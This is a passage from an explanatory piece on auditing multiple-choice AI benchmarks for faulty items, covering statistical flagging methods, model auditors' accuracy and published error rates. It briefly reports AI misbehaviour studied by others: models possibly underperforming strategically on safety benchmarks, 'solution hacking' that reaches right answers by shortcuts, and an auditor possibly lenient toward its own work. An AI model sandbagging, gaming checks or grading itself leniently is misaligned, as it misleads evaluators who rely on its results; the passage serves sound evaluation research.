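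Items without a single best answer mostly appear low in Land and Bikel's ranking, and they account for much of the fall in precision further down the list. A maintainer who reviews only the top 200 would therefore miss many of them. Reviewing items that score just below zero might also help. The split-vote item scores about −0.027, whereas an item that weak models guess and strong models always get right would score about −0.38 in the same panel. But some sound items would also score close to zero, such as very hard ones that few models can answer, so a lower cutoff would produce more false alarms.

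Land and Bikel also removed 137 items before the fit because the most common reply from the generative models was a tie or was invalid. Many of these items had equivalent options, typically like a pair of responses that both prove by the same steps that a function is even. All 137 came from preference benchmarks, where the prompt allowed models to declare a tie. The prompt for ordinary multiple-choice items required exactly one letter, so a model that noticed two good answers had no way to report it. Asking for every defensible letter would be easy and would add some of the option-by-option evidence that a full audit provides.

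### How reliable the reference labels are

The main objection to the 95% figure is that GPT-5.4, rather than a panel of experts, judged which labels were wrong. It received up to three arguments for the benchmark's answer and up to three for the strongest alternative, all written by high-performing models. The score flags questions on which strong models disagree with the benchmark's answer, and GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model. If strong models share a misconception, the score will flag a sound question and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag.

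Land and Bikel acknowledge this but reply that experts could not realistically review some 20,000 items, and that they use the labels to compare ranking methods and estimate precision, not to correct the benchmarks. When they removed GPT-5.4 from the panel, the ranking hardly changed and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This shows that the score doesn't depend heavily on GPT-5.4's own answers but, as they point out, it can't rule out errors that the whole panel shares.

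A manual check found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted the argument for the benchmark's answer when "subjective" would have been the better verdict. The labels therefore probably undercount items with two good answers.

Land and Bikel had no independent check for the GPQA questions, which they considered too specialised for anyone but an expert to judge, so they assumed that every key was correct. This assumption is slightly generous, since Auto Benchmark Audit reported major problems in a few of the questions. It makes little difference to the overall precision because GPQA supplied less than 1% of the fitted items.

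Land and Bikel use the assumption to look for false alarms. The score flagged six of 165 GPQA items, one of them in the top 200. On these items, weak models answered almost at random and strong models agreed on a plausible option other than the key. A good distractor and a wrong key can both produce this pattern, and the response matrix can't distinguish them or rule out a second valid answer. One of the six asks which combination of four pitfalls in genomics is the most common source of errors that are hard to spot. The key lists two of the pitfalls, and the option the strong models agreed on lists three. Experts might reasonably disagree about which is correct, so the item may not be a false alarm.

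### Correlations between items

Simpler statistics can make a split-vote item more likely to be reviewed. Researchers commonly summarise a model's performance by its average score. Truong and colleagues prove that if this average contains all the information in the answers about the model's ability, the answers must follow the *Rasch model*, P = σ(θ − z), where z is the item's difficulty. This is the four-parameter formula with a steepness of 1, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Under the Rasch model, an AI model that gets one item right is more likely to get any other item right, so all items correlate positively, and an item that doesn't fit this pattern is suspect.

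They measure this in three ways:

- *Item-total correlation* compares success on the item with the total score.
- *Tetrachoric correlation* treats each right or wrong answer as the result of a hidden continuous quantity crossing a threshold. It estimates how strongly these quantities correlate for two items, and the method averages the result over all pairs that include the suspect item.
- *Item scalability* compares the item's association with all the other items against the amount one would expect by chance.

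In the split-vote example, the correlation between matching the key and belonging to the stronger half of the panel is about 0.26. For a sound item that the stronger half always gets right, it is about 0.77. A test that flags only negative correlations would miss the split-vote item, but the item would still rank below most sound ones. Reviewers who start with the lowest correlations could therefore reach it, if not too many items in the benchmark have even lower ones. Truong and colleagues found the item about factoring 36 − 9x² this way.

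The first test of the three statistics used GSM8K, where an earlier revision had identified 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three found these questions faster than two baselines based on how much the models' answers varied. Each statistic missed some invalid questions that another caught, so combining them finds more but also gives reviewers more questions to read.

Human reviewers then examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations in each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the three medical sets, a native speaker reviewed the Thai exams, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the mathematics questions. For OpenbookQA and a set of five MMLU subjects, reviewers relied on public references such as Wikipedia. In the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had a real flaw.

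That 84% is the best of nine results, and it counts flaws of every kind, including grading errors. It doesn't measure recall. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed, which suggests that even a revised benchmark doesn't provide a complete list of faults to test against.

To save the experts time, Truong and colleagues also tried having a model review the questions first. The model receives the question, the answer key and several other models' answers. It decides whether the question is valid, assigns an invalid question to one of their three fault categories, and writes a short justification for an expert to check. OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision among the first 100 in GSM8K.

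This result provides almost no evidence about multi-answer items. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, and 93% of those had grading errors. Only about one question was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. The original GSM8K also isn't multiple-choice, so the model had no distractors to judge.

All three correlations rely on the benchmark measuring a single ability. If it measures several, a sound item can look suspicious because it tests something different from the rest. For example, a history question in a set of mostly mathematics questions might correlate weakly or even negatively with the other items if the models that are best at mathematics are not the best at history.

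### The models in the panel

The choice of models affects all of these statistics. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with new ones added every quarter. The forced-ceiling score needs a similar number. Its precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but it fell to 90% with 29 and to 71% with seven.

Many models learn from the same text and share training methods, so they make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel excluded models whose results were too similar (a correlation of 0.8 or more), but they acknowledge that their 114 models still count as fewer than 114 independent ones.

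A model that has memorised the answer key can make a faulty question harder to detect, because it matches the key even when the key is wrong. This may have happened with Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a *reward model* (a model that scores responses for use in training other models). It agreed with the benchmark on 78% of the suspect preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They couldn't check either explanation because Skywork has not released the data.

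*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which fits similar curves to 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, warns that models may also manipulate their answers strategically. If strong models deliberately answered a question badly, or if they refused it and the scoring program counted the refusal as a miss, the question's curve would fall as ability rose, as it does when the answer key is wrong.

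### Which options the models choose

A table of ones and zeros doesn't show which option a model chose when its answer didn't match the key. For the planet item, ten strong models that all choose Neptune would produce the same row of zeros as ten that split among Mars, Venus and Neptune, but only the first pattern suggests a second valid answer.

The *nominal response model*, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock introduced for exams, keeps this information by fitting a separate curve for each option. In the split-vote example, the split would be visible because the curves for both good options would rise with ability while the curves for the two bad ones fell. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) adapts Bock's model to language models, using the probability that a language model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice. It also accounts for how sharply a model concentrates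 its probability, whether it prefers certain positions in the list, and what it falls back on when a question is too difficult. The position term would help with duplicate options, where a habit of choosing the first one could otherwise look like a real preference.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, also use the probabilities of the options, but they need only three small open-weight models. They describe each item by two numbers. One is the probability of the model's favourite option. The other is the *normalised residual entropy*, which measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options. To calculate it, they rescale the other options' probabilities so that they add up to 1, giving p′ for each, and compute

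H = −Σ p′ log₂ p′ / log₂(m − 1),

where m is the number of options. H is 1 if the other options are equally likely and 0 if one of them has all the remaining probability.

Suppose a model gives Saturn and Neptune 48% each, and Mars and Venus 2% each. The top probability is only 0.48, and H is about 0.3 because nearly all the remaining probability is on one option. We would expect both numbers to be low for a question with two good answers, but a model that splits its probability between the right answer and one tempting distractor produces the same values.

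H also varies too much between models to identify individual items. When Song and Park ranked MMLU items by H, the rankings from different small models had an average correlation of only 0.03, and the highest figure for any of the four benchmarks was 0.18. They therefore use the two numbers only to describe whole benchmarks. Plotting every item by its two values gives the "landscape" of the title, and the average distance between points shows how varied the items are. The points are more spread out for MMLU than for ARC, a set of school science questions, but that difference doesn't identify any faulty items.

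To find suspect questions, Song and Park replaced all the distractors with city names, which should make the questions trivial. Accuracy on their MMLU sample rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. They then reviewed the items that models still got wrong.

This test is unsuited to finding a second valid answer because it removes that answer along with the other distractors. The planet item's options would become Saturn, Paris, Seoul and Tokyo, and any model would pass. The test can only show that the key is a poor answer or that the stem doesn't lead to it.

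The test can also cause errors. Models still got 30 items wrong across the four benchmarks, and Song and Park attributed 21 of these errors to the cities. In 15 cases the stem was negative, as in "Which of these is not part of an atom?", for which Paris is a valid answer. In the other six, a city fit the question. One of these asks where people went to try blowfish, and Tokyo is at least as good an answer as the key, "fish market". Of the remaining nine items, which may be faulty, three had a wrong key and three were stories with several plausible continuations.

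To estimate recall, Song and Park used the 373 MMLU items in both their sample and the expert review by Gema and colleagues. The experts had found nine of these faulty. The city test flagged two items, both among the nine, so precision was 100% but recall was only 22%. Adding flags from GPT-4o-mini, which read the questions and looked for unclear stems and options, raised recall to 44% and lowered precision to 36%. These figures are rough because, with only nine faulty items, one more detection would raise recall by 11 points.

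Song and Park chose not to use GPT-4o-mini's judgements about wrong answer keys and multiple correct answers as flags. They explain that such judgements require subject knowledge and tend to produce false alarms that differ from model to model.

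## How accurate model auditors are

Song and Park were reluctant to rely on GPT-4o-mini to find faulty items. To test how accurate a model auditor is, researchers run it on items that experts have already judged and count its mistakes. The choice of measure matters because faulty items are rare, so an auditor can score well on the wrong measure without finding any.

### Precision, recall and chance agreement

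Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are unsound, and an auditor flags 70% of the unsound items and 5% of the sound ones. It would find 28 of the 40 unsound items and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 sound ones.

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 28 of 76, or 37%.
- *Recall* is the share of unsound items that the auditor flags: 28 of 40, or 70%.
- *F1* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.48.

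Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94%, lower than the 96% an auditor would get by passing every item without reading it.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is 0.94. The auditor flags 7.6% of items and the experts flag 4%, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.076 × 0.04 + 0.924 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89, and κ is about 0.45. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the auditor that passes everything scores 0.

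All of these figures except recall depend on how common unsound items are. The same auditor looks much better on a test set where half the items are unsound:

| | 40 unsound items in 1,000 | 500 unsound items in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 28 | 350 |
| False flags | 48 | 25 |
| Precision | 37% | 93% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| κ | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Most of the flags are wrong, though a maintainer who read only the second column would expect nearly all of them to be right. Recall and the false-alarm rate are safer to apply to a new benchmark, provided its faults are about as hard to spot.

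### Where the reference labels come from

Auditors are usually tested against expert labels, but experts don't always agree. When three of Gema and colleagues' annotators judged whether the same MMLU items had errors, their agreement (κ) was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. When an auditor disagrees with a label in those last two subjects, the label may be wrong. If a model supplies the labels, the test measures agreement with that model. Land and Bikel's 95% precision, for example, was measured against labels from GPT-5.4.

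Experts also have to label many items to measure recall when the fault is rare. An estimate within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 faulty items. If 1.54% of items have multiple correct answers, as in MMLU, experts would have to review a random sample of about 6,500 items to find that many.

A researcher can test an auditor with less work by planting defects, which means replacing one distractor in a sound item with a second correct answer and checking whether the auditor notices. But planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews fourteen reports on automated checks, including a test of GPT-4 on 43 dental questions with naturally occurring flaws. GPT-4 found all seven duplicates but only three of eight flawed distractors. Duplicates are also the simplest defect to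 plant, so a test built from them would overstate how well the auditor finds subtler defects.

GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws in the dental test, but every question had a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have flagged a good question. An auditor that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. A useful test also needs questions without flaws, preferably with tempting distractors that experts have ruled out.

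Researchers can also save experts' time by having them review equal numbers of flagged and passed items, but this distorts recall unless the researchers correct for it. In the illustrative benchmark, the auditor passed 924 items and missed 12 faults among them. If experts reviewed all 76 flagged items and a random 76 of the passed ones, they would expect to find only one missed fault, and recall would appear to be 28 out of 29, or 97%. Each passed item in the sample represents about twelve passed items in the benchmark, so the missed fault should count as twelve, which corrects recall to 28 out of 40, or 70%.

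### Early tests on MMLU

Gema and colleagues used their 5,700 re-annotated items to test four models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model had to classify items as "ok" or "not ok". The simplest prompt contained only the instruction, while the longest gave two examples of each error type and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Claude 3 Opus did best. Its highest recall was 49% (F1 0.24), and its highest F1 was 0.35 (recall 45%). When a search program added the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs to the simplest prompt, recall rose from 27% to 83%, but F1 rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Precision must therefore have fallen, from about 27% to about 17%, though the published scores seem to be averages over subjects, so these figures are estimates. The model found more errors largely because it flagged far more items, and a reviewer would have had to read about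 six flagged items to find one real error.

Gema and colleagues concluded that automatic detection was not reliable enough to produce a high-quality dataset. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2024, but it doesn't show what current models can do. The scores are also weak evidence of how well models detect multi-answer items in particular, because a model could label a question "not ok" without identifying the fault.

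### BenchMarker's 19 rules

Newer models do better in tests of *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that has models check multiple-choice items against 19 rules from education research. Tarrant and colleagues applied the same rules to nursing exams in 2006. Some rules cover format, such as listing numerical options in ascending order and avoiding "none of the above". Others cover clarity, such as stating the full problem in the question stem. The rules also cover clues that give the answer away, such as a correct option that repeats words from the stem.

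One rule requires each question to have exactly one best answer. A question that breaks this rule asks where you could get something made of wool that can't be worn, and its answer choices include both "fabric store" and "clothing factory".

The auditing model, which the team calls the judge, receives a separate prompt for each rule. Each prompt contains a definition, three items that break the rule and three that follow it. The judge returns a pass or a fail, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Each prompt also includes an instruction to pass borderline cases. That should reduce false alarms, but it probably also makes the judge miss some multi-answer items, since many of them are borderline.

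The team compared 23 models with human labels, each of which records whether one item breaks one rule. There were 3,419 labels on items from benchmarks used in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models, and 4,123 existing labels on university exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest κ on both sets among the 23:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | NLP benchmark items | University exam items |
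|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of passing everything | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| κ | 0.53 | 0.33 |

On the exam items, Gemini's accuracy was lower than that of an auditor that passes everything. Its F1 was also lower than on the NLP items, mostly because the exams had a lower base rate of violations. About 26% of the NLP labels record a violation, compared with 7% or 8% of the exam labels. The published scores imply that Gemini caught about 67% of violations in the NLP items and about 60% in the exam items, with a false-alarm rate of 12% or 13% in both. The lower base rate reduced its precision from about 65% to about 29%.

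The human labels on the NLP items have limits too. One computer science researcher labelled them all, and another labelled 50 items per rule as a check. They agreed on at least 85% of those items for every rule, but this figure isn't corrected for chance. On a rule that 10% of items break, two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. A computer scientist can easily see that numbers are out of order, but may not know whether a graduate-level law question has a second defensible answer.

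The team also used GPT-5's verdicts to choose which NLP items to label. For each type of check in each dataset, they took up to ten items that GPT-5 had flagged and ten that it had passed. This may overstate the measured recall of GPT-5 and of any model that misses the same faults.

### Scores for detecting a second correct answer

An average over 19 rules hides large differences between them. *BenchMarker* reports a separate score on the one-best-answer rule for only one model, Command R, an open-weight model from Cohere. Its κ was 0.26, compared with 0.94 for spotting "none of the above". The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the one-best-answer rule in its own audits because it had the highest κ of the models tested, so those audits were presumably more reliable than Command R's score suggests.

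An older tool, SAQUET, combines fixed text rules with model judgements. Moore and Diana report that its F1 score for detecting multiple correct answers ranged from 0 to 0.46, depending on the subject. Only 12 of the 271 test questions had this flaw, which is too few for a firm estimate. For example, an auditor that found six of the 12 could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 25% to 75%.

SAQUET's reported accuracy was 94.13% over 5,149 decisions. Moore and Diana calculate that an auditor that passed everything would have scored 93.09%. Moore led the work on SAQUET and co-wrote five of the fourteen reports in the review, so this criticism comes from an insider. The BenchMarker team also ran SAQUET on both of their own label sets. F1 was 0.52 on the exam items, for which SAQUET's developers had optimised it, and 0.40 on the NLP items, which is a reason to test an auditor on items that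 weren't used to build it.

A clinical pharmacology test in the same review used the models' answers instead of a rubric. It flagged a question as possibly ambiguous when two models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. It found 6 of 17 problem questions (35.3% recall) and raised five false flags (54.6% precision). The low recall is unsurprising, since this method would miss the planet item.

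Moore and Diana recommend publishing counts of right and wrong verdicts for each rule and subject, with the number of faulty examples and the uncertainty, instead of one overall score. They also point out that good detection doesn't show that acting on the flags improves a test. In *BenchMarker*'s repair experiment, for example, models often introduced new flaws while fixing old ones.

### How auditors go wrong

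*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines auditors' mistakes more closely. It compares how three auditors checked models' solutions to science problems for *solution hacking*, in which a model reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or some other shortcut, without the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. Checking solutions differs from judging the answer options in a benchmark question, but both require an auditor to distinguish a sound argument from one that only looks sound.

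Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without seeing the auditors' verdicts. The final auditor was a majority vote of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with no model voting on its own solutions. It agreed with the experts on about 75% of solutions, wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones and missed 39% of the hacked ones.

Many of the misses occurred because the auditor accepted a plausible argument without checking it. In one case, a model's solution stated that exhaustive testing had shown a number to be prime. The auditor accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Recall was 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors in physics and chemistry to auditors being unable to redo the work themselves, which no change to the prompt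 can fix. If an auditor of benchmark items can't work out whether a distractor is true, it would likewise be prone to accept a familiar key.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake and invent a defence for a weak distractor. None of these studies measures how often this happens, but two results suggest that it is a risk. When Ren and colleagues tightened their rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the solutions, and its κ with the experts was only 0.20. Claude 3 Opus, as described above, flagged many more MMLU items when it had extra paragraphs to draw on. An auditor that is told to look for faults, or that has plenty of material to argue from, may find faults in sound items. Researchers could measure this directly by including sound items as controls and counting how many of the distractors ruled out by experts the auditor calls correct.

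A model may also be lenient toward its own work. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. This is weak evidence of bias, because GPT-5.2's solutions may have had fewer flaws. The other two auditors flagged 21.6% of them, compared with about 26% of a mixed sample of 300. Ren and colleagues excluded self-audits to compare models fairly, although this lowered agreement with the experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. The same precaution makes sense for benchmarks whose questions or distractors came from a model, such as *KLEAR*.

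### Whether agreement among auditors helps

Combining several auditors could greatly improve precision if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a second auditor with the same error rates checks the illustrative benchmark, and only items that both auditors flag go to review. With independent mistakes, about 20 unsound items and two or three sound ones would remain, so precision would rise from 37% to 89%, but recall would fall to 49%. If the second auditor made exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision and recall would stay the same.

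Ren and colleagues' results suggest that strong models' mistakes are not independent. On a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude agreed with a κ of 0.81. On the 180 solutions the team used to calibrate its prompts, their κ with the experts was only 0.53 and 0.52. If two auditors' mistakes are independent, the correlation between their verdicts equals the product of their correlations with the correct labels. κ behaves in nearly the same way when all parties flag similar shares of items, so if the models' mistakes were independent, their κ with each other would be about 0.53 × 0.52 ≈ 0.28, roughly a third of the observed value.

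However, this calculation assumes the experts are always right, and only one expert labelled each solution. If both auditors correlated with the truth at 0.9 and the experts at only 0.59, the figures would still be 0.81 and 0.53, but the auditors would be the better judges. The actual accuracies are probably between these two cases. The false primality claim was clearly the auditor's error, but the experts marked some cases as borderline. About 3% of the sampled problems were defective, and two of these led an auditor to flag a solution wrongly.

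Using several auditors is still reasonable. The voting panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for Gemini alone. A majority vote among models from different developers also limits the effect of one overly strict model. GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of the 300 solutions, while Gemini and Claude flagged about 26%. In the pharmacology test, agreement between two models raised the chance that a question had a problem from about 20% to 55%, and two answers cost little.

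But the gains from combining auditors are modest, and including a weaker auditor can cancel them. The panel's κ on the calibration set was 0.547, and Gemini's alone was 0.529. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of Claude, the panel's κ fell to 0.464, and with Qwen3.7-Max it fell to 0.439. The gain was also small in BenchMarker, where the best combination of three open-weight models reached a κ of 0.391, compared with 0.376 for Command R alone.

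Agreement between auditors that an item is sound deserves particular caution. In the illustrative benchmark, one auditor misses 12 unsound items. Two such auditors would both miss only three or four if their mistakes were independent, but all 12 if their mistakes were identical, and their agreement would then make the maintainer more confident in those 12 items. Agreement among strong auditors is therefore a good reason to review a flagged item early, but not to skip expert review. After two strong models have given their verdicts, a calculation or a reliable reference will often add more than a third model's vote because it is less likely to repeat their mistakes.

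## How often audits find several valid answers

Published rates of faulty benchmark questions range from about 5% to more than 50%, and most combine every kind of fault. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing who judged the questions, how the team chose them, and whether it counted multiple valid answers separately from wrong answer keys and vague question wording.

### An audit of medical questions

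*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. MedQA-USMLE comes from the US licensing exam and MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams. MedBullets consists of patient cases written for exam preparation. Each PubMedQA question gives a study's abstract and research question, with the options "yes", "no" and "maybe". All twelve models answered the same 1,448 questions correctly (47%) and missed the same 107 (3.5%).

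The 107 misses looked suspicious because on 94 of them, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option other than the key. Some of these questions have garbled options, and one refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include. For others, the answer depends on how one interprets a cautious finding. One PubMedQA question asks whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than the patient's age and hormone level. The key is "maybe", but all twelve models chose "yes". A reader could defend either answer when a study reports an advantage but hedges it.

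Models can also make the same mistake, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve models, to audit 612 questions. These were the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four highest-scoring models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve solved. They shuffled the groups together and hid the models' answers.

The auditor received the question, the options and the key, and had to pick its own answer before judging the key. It could then mark the key as correct, wrong or outdated, mark the question as ambiguous or flawed, or accept the key but mark another option as equally defensible. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 flags. A flag was kept only if this reviewer also rejected the key, which left 125 flags.

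| Group of questions | Number in the four benchmarks | Audited | Flags that stood | Flags for an equally defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 445 | 60 | 15 (3.4%) |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 107 | 65 | 22 (20.6%) |
| Solved by all twelve models | 1,448 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All other questions | 1,076 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 3,076 | 612 | 125 | 37 |

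The other 88 flags were for ambiguous or flawed questions (63), wrong keys (22) and outdated keys (3). Some of the 63 probably belong with the 37 flagged for multiple valid answers, since a vague stem can make a second option defensible. The audit flagged between 37 and 100 multi-answer items, depending on how many of the 63 are included.

The audit's design could have made the auditor miss multi-answer items. The auditor saw the key before choosing its own answer, which could have anchored it to the key, and it rated the key instead of judging every option. The second review also works better for wrong keys than for multi-answer items, because a reviewer can successfully defend a key even when another option is just as good. But that review rejected only 11 flags of any kind, so it can't have removed many multi-answer items.

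The auditor may also flag questions that are sound. It flagged none of the 60 questions that every model solved, even on its first pass, so if those questions are sound, its false-alarm rate on easy questions is probably below 5%. The rate could be much higher on hard questions, where the auditor may not know the answer either. Of the 94 questions with a strong consensus against the key, 59 remained flagged, and for 45 of them the second reviewer's own answer matched the one the models had chosen. That agreement could mean that the key is wrong or incomplete, or that another model has the same misconception.

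The 37 questions are only suspected of having more than one valid answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the whole audit as model-based, and only clinicians can settle whether the flags are right. Clinicians had not yet reviewed them, but the flagged questions have been released for them to check, along with the auditor's and the reviewer's reasons.

### From 37 flags to a rate

Dividing the 37 questions found to have more than one valid answer by all 3,076 questions gives 1.2%, which is misleadingly low because it treats the 2,464 unaudited questions as sound. Dividing by the 612 audited questions gives 6.0%, but Nananukul and Kejriwal picked most of those questions because models had trouble with them, so this figure is misleadingly high.

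The rate for the whole collection is a weighted average of the rates in the four groups, where each group's weight is its share of the 3,076 questions:

rate = 0.145 × 3.4% + 0.035 × 20.6% + 0.471 × p₁ + 0.350 × p₂

Here p₁ is the rate among the questions that every model solved, and p₂ is the rate among the 1,076 questions in the last group. The first two terms add up to 1.2%, so the overall rate is at least 1.2% if the 37 flags are right and the auditor missed nothing in the two groups it covered completely. It is exactly 1.2% only if p₁ and p₂ are both zero.

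If a share p₁ of the group has a second valid answer, a random sample of 60 contains no such question with probability of about (1 − p₁)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p₁ is 4.9%. Finding none in 60 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 questions, which would add 2.3 points to the overall rate. For a sample of n questions with no faults, this upper limit is about 3/n, so the auditor would have had to check about 300 questions and find no faults to lower it to 1%.

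Questions that all twelve models solved may still have more than one valid answer. If each model picked at random between two equally good answers, all twelve would match the key only about once in 4,000 cases, but models don't pick at random. On the question about planets with rings, all twelve would probably choose Saturn, and so would the auditor. An audit that flagged none of 300 questions would therefore not rule out this kind of item.

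There is no limit on p₂. On the 1,076 questions in the last group, the four leading models agreed, but some of the twelve models matched the key and others did not. In most cases, the leading models were probably right and a weaker one made a mistake. On some questions, though, the leading models may have agreed on an option other than the key while a weaker model chose the key. Land and Bikel's work suggests that this can be a sign of a wrong key or a second valid answer, so the audit should have checked at least a random sample of this group.

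If p₂ were 3.4%, the same as in the group where the leading models disagreed, it would add another 1.2 points to the overall rate. If p₁ were also at its upper limit, the overall rate would be about 4.7%. The audit is therefore compatible with any overall rate from 1.2% to nearly 5%, but the upper figure depends on a guess about more than a third of the questions.

### A random sample of public-health questions

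Drawing items at random from the whole benchmark avoids most of these difficulties. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, did this for PubHealthBench, a set of about 8,000 questions on UK government health guidance. They had Llama 3.3 70B write the questions from official documents, each with one correct answer and six distractors, and instructed it not to include distractors that might also be correct. A second model then screened 15,666 candidate questions and removed 1,226 as potentially faulty.

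Staff at the UK Health Security Agency with experience in data science or public health reviewed 800 of the finished questions, chosen at random. They judged about 5.5% to be ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, a distractor was as good an answer as the key. These distractors had got through despite the warning in the prompt and the automated screen.

The team doesn't give an exact count of questions with more than one valid answer. Its reviewers sorted questions into "good", "acceptable" and "invalid", with no separate category for this fault. Since a majority means more than half, these questions make up between about 2.8% and 5.5% of the sample.

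The confidence interval covers only sampling error, and the reviewers' judgement adds further uncertainty. Two reviewers checked each of the first 150 questions, and the whole group settled disagreements. A single reviewer then checked each of the remaining 650. Harris and colleagues describe the boundary between a challenging distractor and an equally valid answer as subjective. Earlier in the project, two experts labelled 150 questions from a rougher version of the question generator and agreed on 81% of them, with a κ of only 0.39. Different reviewers could therefore have found a noticeably different rate in the same 800 questions.

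The models' scores are a rough check on the reviewers. On the questions the reviewers called invalid, the 24 models tested matched the answer key 60% of the time on average. Blind guessing among seven options would match it 14% of the time, so the key is usually one of the reasonable answers, as the reviewers reported. The team takes this as support for its estimate that a perfect model would score about 97%.

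However, GPT-4.1 matched the key on 79% of the invalid questions. The expected rate would be only 50% if every invalid question had exactly two equally good answers and models chose evenly between them. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the questions were new. Models may tend to favour the same answers as the question writer, or the keyed answer may be slightly better than its rival in some of the cases that reviewers considered a tie. If the keyed answer is better in those cases, the reviewers overestimated the number of questions with more than one valid answer.

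### APTBench

The highest rate for a recent benchmark comes from software engineering questions in APTBench, a test for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants or agents. *Before They Can Solve* audited all 1,682 questions in four of the benchmark's components. An automated review applied a rubric developed with the help of an AI agent, running code and inspecting the software project where necessary. The review classed 727 questions (43.2%) as invalid, meaning that the question doesn't support the keyed answer as the only correct one.

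| APTBench component | Share invalid | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Handle Error | 90.5% | 133 of 147 |
| Test Patch | 42.5% | 450 of 1,060 |
| Plan | 33.3% | 81 of 243 |
| Fix Patch | 27.2% | 63 of 232 |

The 727 include both wrong keys and multi-answer items, and the team doesn't count them separately, so 43.2% is not the share of questions with several good answers. The item with the identical options A and C is one of the 81 invalid questions in the Plan component. An example from Handle Error has a wrong key instead. The question is how somebody processed a particular dataset, but the keyed answer is to reinstall a software library.

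The team also doesn't report having human experts check the automated verdicts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. One result gives some reason to suspect that the rubric was strict, or at least that many of the invalid questions have a reasonable key. When the team ran APTBench on ten base models, accuracy on Handle Error had a rank correlation of 0.77 with how well the finished versions of those models later fixed real software bugs. The correlation would probably be much weaker if the keys of nine in ten questions were arbitrary. Ten models is a small sample, but the result makes more sense if capable models can often tell which answer the question writer had in mind, as they could with Saturn.

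The team uses the audit to argue for a new test in which software checks that the key solves the task and that every distractor fails. The team therefore has an interest in the audit's result, which doesn't make the audit wrong but is a reason to have outsiders review a sample of the 727.

### Virology and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU's virology section has a well-known high error rate, but few of the errors involve questions with several correct answers. In 2024, Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 random virology questions and found errors in 57, the highest rate of MMLU's 57 subjects. The human annotators attributed 33 of the errors to wrong keys, 14 to unclear questions and only 4 to multiple correct answers, though elsewhere the paper gives 30 and 15 for the first two. One wrong key gives sending the US army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the wrong keys belong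 to fairly simple questions, and the annotators suspected that the answers were scrambled when somebody extracted the questions from a textbook.

Four of 100 virology questions had more than one valid answer, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 10% for the subject's rate. That interval includes the 1.54% that Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU as a whole, so virology may have no more multi-answer questions than other subjects, even though it has the most errors.

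Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-search agent and human experts. It reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's developers later put expert disagreement in this area closer to 18%.

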